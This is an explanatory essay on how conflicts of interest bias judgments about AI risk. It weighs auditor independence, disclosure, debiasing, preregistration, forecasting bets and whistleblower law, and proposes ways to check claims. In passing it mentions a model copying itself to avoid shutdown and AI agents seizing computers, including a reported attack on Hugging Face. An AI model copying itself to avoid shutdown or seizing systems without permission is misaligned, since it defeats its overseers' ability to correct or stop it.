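In the Indian state of Gujarat, many heavily polluting factories must have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year. Factories normally choose their own auditors and pay them. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that changed this arrangement for a random half of 473 plants. Working with the state regulator, the researchers assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent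 engineers made unannounced visits to remeasure a random fifth of the readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were closer to the engineers'.

Under the usual arrangement, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading within the legal limit. The reform cut these false reports by about 80 percent. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better auditors. The plants also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average.

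Gujarat already had rules meant to keep auditors honest. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, which was often less than a proper audit would have cost. This suggests that some auditors never took all the measurements.

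The experiment is a limited guide to AI for two reasons. Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much of the improvement came from random assignment, better pay or the repeat measurements. Much of the false reporting was also probably deliberate, so the results are clearer evidence that incentives change what auditors report than that they change what auditors believe.

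The AI audit measures of 2026 mostly keep the arrangement that failed in Gujarat:

| Measure | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who rechecks the auditor's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat reform | Researchers, at random | A central pool | Independent engineers, for one reading in five |
| Anthropic's pledge to embed outside evaluators | Apparently the lab | Depends on the evaluator | No routine recheck |
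| White House accord | The company | Presumably the company | No routine recheck |
| Illinois Senate Bill 315, from 2028 | The company | The company, whatever the result | No routine recheck |
| California Assembly Bill 1405, from 2029 | The company | The company | The state, if someone complains |

Six companies signed the White House accord in September. They promised internal controls, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it doesn't set up a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method.

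Illinois went further by making annual audits compulsory for large frontier developers. New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but it was dropped during negotiations in which the industry had a lot of influence, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state senate passed bars the company and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and bars fees that depend on the findings. These rules stop a company from paying for a good report, but not from hiring a more lenient auditor the next year. The auditor also mainly checks whether the company followed its own safety plan, so a company with a weak plan could pass an honest audit.

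California will require anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law to join a public register. *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) bars auditors from checking their own work, but it doesn't treat reasonable pay from the audited company as a conflict of interest by itself. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from working for the company for a year after the audit. The final law bars this only during the audit, so an auditor who hopes to work for the company can take a job there as soon as the audit ends.

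A state could copy Gujarat more closely by charging the labs a fee, assigning evaluators at random from a qualified list, and having a second team repeat a fifth of the tests. Illinois already plans to charge large developers for the cost of administering its law. The main obstacle is probably that few people can do this work, and many of them know each other or hope to work at a lab. The method also works only for claims that a second team can check, such as whether a model helps with a cyberattack, and not for estimates of the probability of extinction.

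Some evaluators try to protect their independence by refusing payment. METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for evaluating their models, though the companies have given it free access and computing credits. Refusing payment removes one motive to please a company, but evaluators still need the company to invite them back.

### Selling shares or stepping aside

American law bars federal officials from working on matters that would affect their own finances. Officials who have to sell shares for this reason can postpone the tax on their gains, which makes selling easier. A lab could likewise use cash instead of shares to pay the staff who judge whether a model is safe. Unless it raised their salaries to make up for the missing shares, this would push ambitious people out of safety work. People without shares can still fear losing their salary, as Joe Carlsmith noted.

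Recusal, or stepping aside from a decision, is harder for a lab than for a government. A government official with a conflict of interest can hand the decision to a colleague without one, but almost everyone at a lab owns shares. The lab would have to hand the decision to outsiders, or to a small group of staff who had never received equity.

### Telling people about the conflict

Disclosing a conflict of interest is easier than removing it, so disclosure is much more common. In 2005 Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published an experiment that suggests disclosure can make people's judgments worse. People estimated the value of the coins in a jar that they saw briefly from a distance, with help from an adviser who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. These advisers suggested about $20 on average when they kept this secret and about $24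 when they disclosed it. Estimators discounted the advice more when they knew about the conflict, but not enough to offset the higher suggestions, so their estimates were worse than those of people who didn't know.

The advisers may have felt that it was acceptable to mislead a listener who had been warned, or they may have exaggerated to offset the skepticism they expected. Both explanations could apply to a lab executive who begins by admitting that he is biased.

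Later research is more favourable to disclosure. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found in 2014 that when advisers could choose whether to have a conflict of interest, more of them avoided one if they would have to disclose it. Advisers in the coin experiment had no such choice, because the researchers assigned the conflict. The 2014 finding suggests that disclosure rules may help most before someone accepts shares or a grant.

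People who learn about a conflict of interest evidently have little idea how much to discount for it, and they don't always discount too little. In 2012 Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues showed 269 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials. The doctors trusted trials less if a drug company had paid for them, even when the trials were rigorous. But when Leslie John and colleagues told randomly chosen reviewers at a medical journal about authors' conflicts of interest, the disclosures made no detectable difference to their ratings across nearly 1,500 submitted papers.

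Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticised a "giant loophole" in the White House accord. A note with the article disclosed that her company sells the kind of AI assurance services the article discusses, so she could profit from stricter rules about auditors. Readers can still check her criticism against the accord, which lets the companies choose their own auditors, so her interest is not a reason to dismiss it. Her interest matters more if she predicts how well accredited auditors would do the job.

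### Considering the opposite

Telling people to be unbiased does very little. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston repeated the experiment in which students read conflicting studies of the death penalty. The students they told to be as objective as possible remained biased. They told others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had reached the opposite result, and this removed the bias in how those students rated the studies.

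A similar exercise worked in the motorcycle case, where pairs of students played plaintiff and defendant. Linda Babcock, Loewenstein and Samuel Issacharoff told some pairs about self-serving bias and asked them to list the weaknesses in their own case. Only 4 percent of these pairs failed to settle, compared with 35 percent of the others. Babcock and Loewenstein had found that merely telling people about the bias didn't help.

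Anyone who follows AI can try both exercises for free. A sceptic who dismisses an alarming test because the setting was artificial can ask whether she would have raised this objection if the model had behaved well. But the experiments were short, and the students who took part had little to lose. A person with a strong motive could also list only trivial weaknesses.

### Answering to someone

Having to justify a judgment can make people think harder, depending on the audience and the timing. In a 1999 review, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability makes people more self-critical mainly when they learn of it before making up their minds, and when they don't know the audience's views but the audience is well informed and cares about accuracy and sound reasoning. People who know what the audience thinks tend to move towards that view, and those who have already committed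 themselves look for arguments to defend what they said.

This is a problem for a safety team that reports to executives who have announced a launch date, because the team knows which answer the executives want. Under the White House accord, the internal team and the outside auditor both report to a committee of the company's board. Its members may care a great deal about safety, but everyone knows they are also responsible for the company's success. A better audience might be a panel of outside specialists whom the team hasn't met and who agree beforehand on how they will judge its reasoning.

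### Predictions and bets

Writing down a prediction or a standard before seeing the evidence makes it harder to change unnoticed. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of heart disease treatments funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit. Of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register in advance which outcome they would measure, only 2 did. Other things changed around the same time, so registration may not explain the whole difference.

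The Illinois law applies the same idea to AI companies. The senate's version requires large developers to publish their thresholds for deciding whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. If they make a material change to their safety plan, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons. A company could still weaken a threshold that its new model was about to cross, but it would have to disclose the change.

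Scoring gives forecasters a reason to say what they believe. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, counting an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If Petra thinks an event is 10 percent likely and says so, her expected score is 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09. If she says 30 percent to sound alarming, it rises to 0.1 × 0.7² + 0.9 × 0.3² = 0.13.

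Paying people for correct answers can also discourage them from saying things they don't believe. In 2015 John Bullock and colleagues reported that small payments reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers to factual questions by more than half. But payment is less effective when people have convinced themselves that what they say is true, as the debaters with assigned sides had.

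Neither scores nor bets can reward accurate forecasts of extinction itself. If Petra bets Omar that AI will kill everyone by 2036 and she is right, nobody will be alive to settle the bet. Scoring has the same problem. Forecasters receive a score only if they survive, so a forecast of zero earns the best score, whatever the real danger.

Someone who bets on human extinction can't collect after winning, so one solution is to pay the pessimist first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hadn't ended the world by 2030. This is the same as a 13-year loan at about 5.5 percent a year above inflation. Someone who could borrow at 3 percent should prefer an ordinary loan even if she was sure that everyone would die, because extinction would cancel that debt too. We therefore can't infer much from the bet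 about how likely either man thought extinction was, and a pessimist who turns down such an offer may still be sincere.

Bets on earlier events can pay out. Petra and Omar could bet on whether a named evaluator will report by 2028 that a model can copy itself and avoid being shut down. But such events may not resolve much of the disagreement, as the sceptics and concerned experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's project found when they looked for cruxes.

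Another substitute is to reward forecasters for predicting what a separate group of skilled forecasters will say about extinction. The first group can collect the reward immediately, and has a reason to think about which arguments would persuade careful people. But if both groups share a bias, the method rewards the first group for predicting that bias.

### Protecting people who disagree

Legal protection for whistleblowers lets other people hear from staff who disagree with their employer, though it doesn't make anyone's judgment less biased. California's Senate Bill 53 protects people who disclose significant health and safety risks from frontier models, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025). Illinois also requires large developers to let staff report dangers anonymously and to update them every month on what the company has done. New York's law on frontier models has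 no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The Illinois senate's text protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, and only when they report to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. Jacob Coxon worked on training models and posted his warning online, so he probably would not have met either condition. Other employees must rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

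The same text forbids contracts that stop these employees from going to the authorities. This ban would not necessarily prevent a company from paying people to stay silent in public. OpenAI dropped the agreements that had forbidden former staff to criticise it, but a new non-disparagement clause could apparently be legal in Illinois if it still allowed reports to the authorities.

Rewards may matter as much as protection. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, and 14 percent in other industries. The industries differ in other ways, but the gap is large. The Illinois senate's text puts fines into a state fund and sets aside no share for the whistleblower. But rewards would create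 a new conflict of interest, since a whistleblower would gain from making a problem sound worse.

### Checking an interested claim

Most readers can't choose a lab's auditor or change its contracts. They can still deal sensibly with a claim about AI risk from someone who has a stake in it:

1. Write down how likely you think the claim is before considering who made it. If it is vague, restate it so that it could turn out false.
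2. Separate what you can check from what you have to take on trust, and check what you can.
3. For the rest, ask which way the speaker's interests push, and whether you would have said so before hearing the claim.
4. Look for what the speaker left out, preferably with help from someone whose interests differ.
5. Imagine that someone on the other side had offered equally good evidence. If you would have rejected it, be equally strict here.
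6. Revise your estimate, and note what would change it again.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei warned that a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. A claim that something "could" happen is hard to disprove, so a reader might restate the warning as a prediction that by September 2027 AI agents will seize control of computers at a thousand organisations without permission. She might judge this 4 percent likely. She can confirm that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, but she has to trust Amodei's judgment about how quickly such attacks will grow.

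His interests are mixed, since a coordinated slowdown might suit Anthropic but a public scare could have hurt its coming share sale. She therefore gives his judgment somewhat less weight. His warning also doesn't establish how well defenders would respond, so she looks for a security researcher who owns no AI shares. Finally, she asks whether she would accept a sceptic's forecast based on a single reassuring incident. She wouldn't, so she treats the July attack as limited evidence too. If she judges that everything she has learned is 1.5 times as likely under a true prediction as under a false one, her estimate should rise to about 6 percent. She makes a note to revisit the estimate in September 2027, or sooner if another swarm attacks several companies at once.

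That same month, after signing the White House accord, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that it should give people "more confidence" that each lab's technology will work as intended, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The reader restates this as a claim that the audits will find serious faults before they cause harm, and gives it an initial probability of 30 percent. She can check that the companies signed, that the accord is voluntary, and that no government body appoints the auditors. But she has to take Zuckerberg's word that the companies will choose strict auditors and act on what they find.

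This time she can easily predict how the speaker's interests would bias him. Meta would probably prefer a voluntary promise to a new law, so Zuckerberg had reason to praise the accord whether or not it would work. He doesn't say who the auditors will be or whether the public will see their reports. A safety charity's promise to hire an auditor of its own choice wouldn't reassure her much either, so she stays close to 30 percent. She doesn't lower her estimate just because Zuckerberg is optimistic, since he would probably have said the same about a good accord. She would raise it if the companies let someone else choose the auditors, or if an early audit found a serious fault and the company delayed a launch to fix it.
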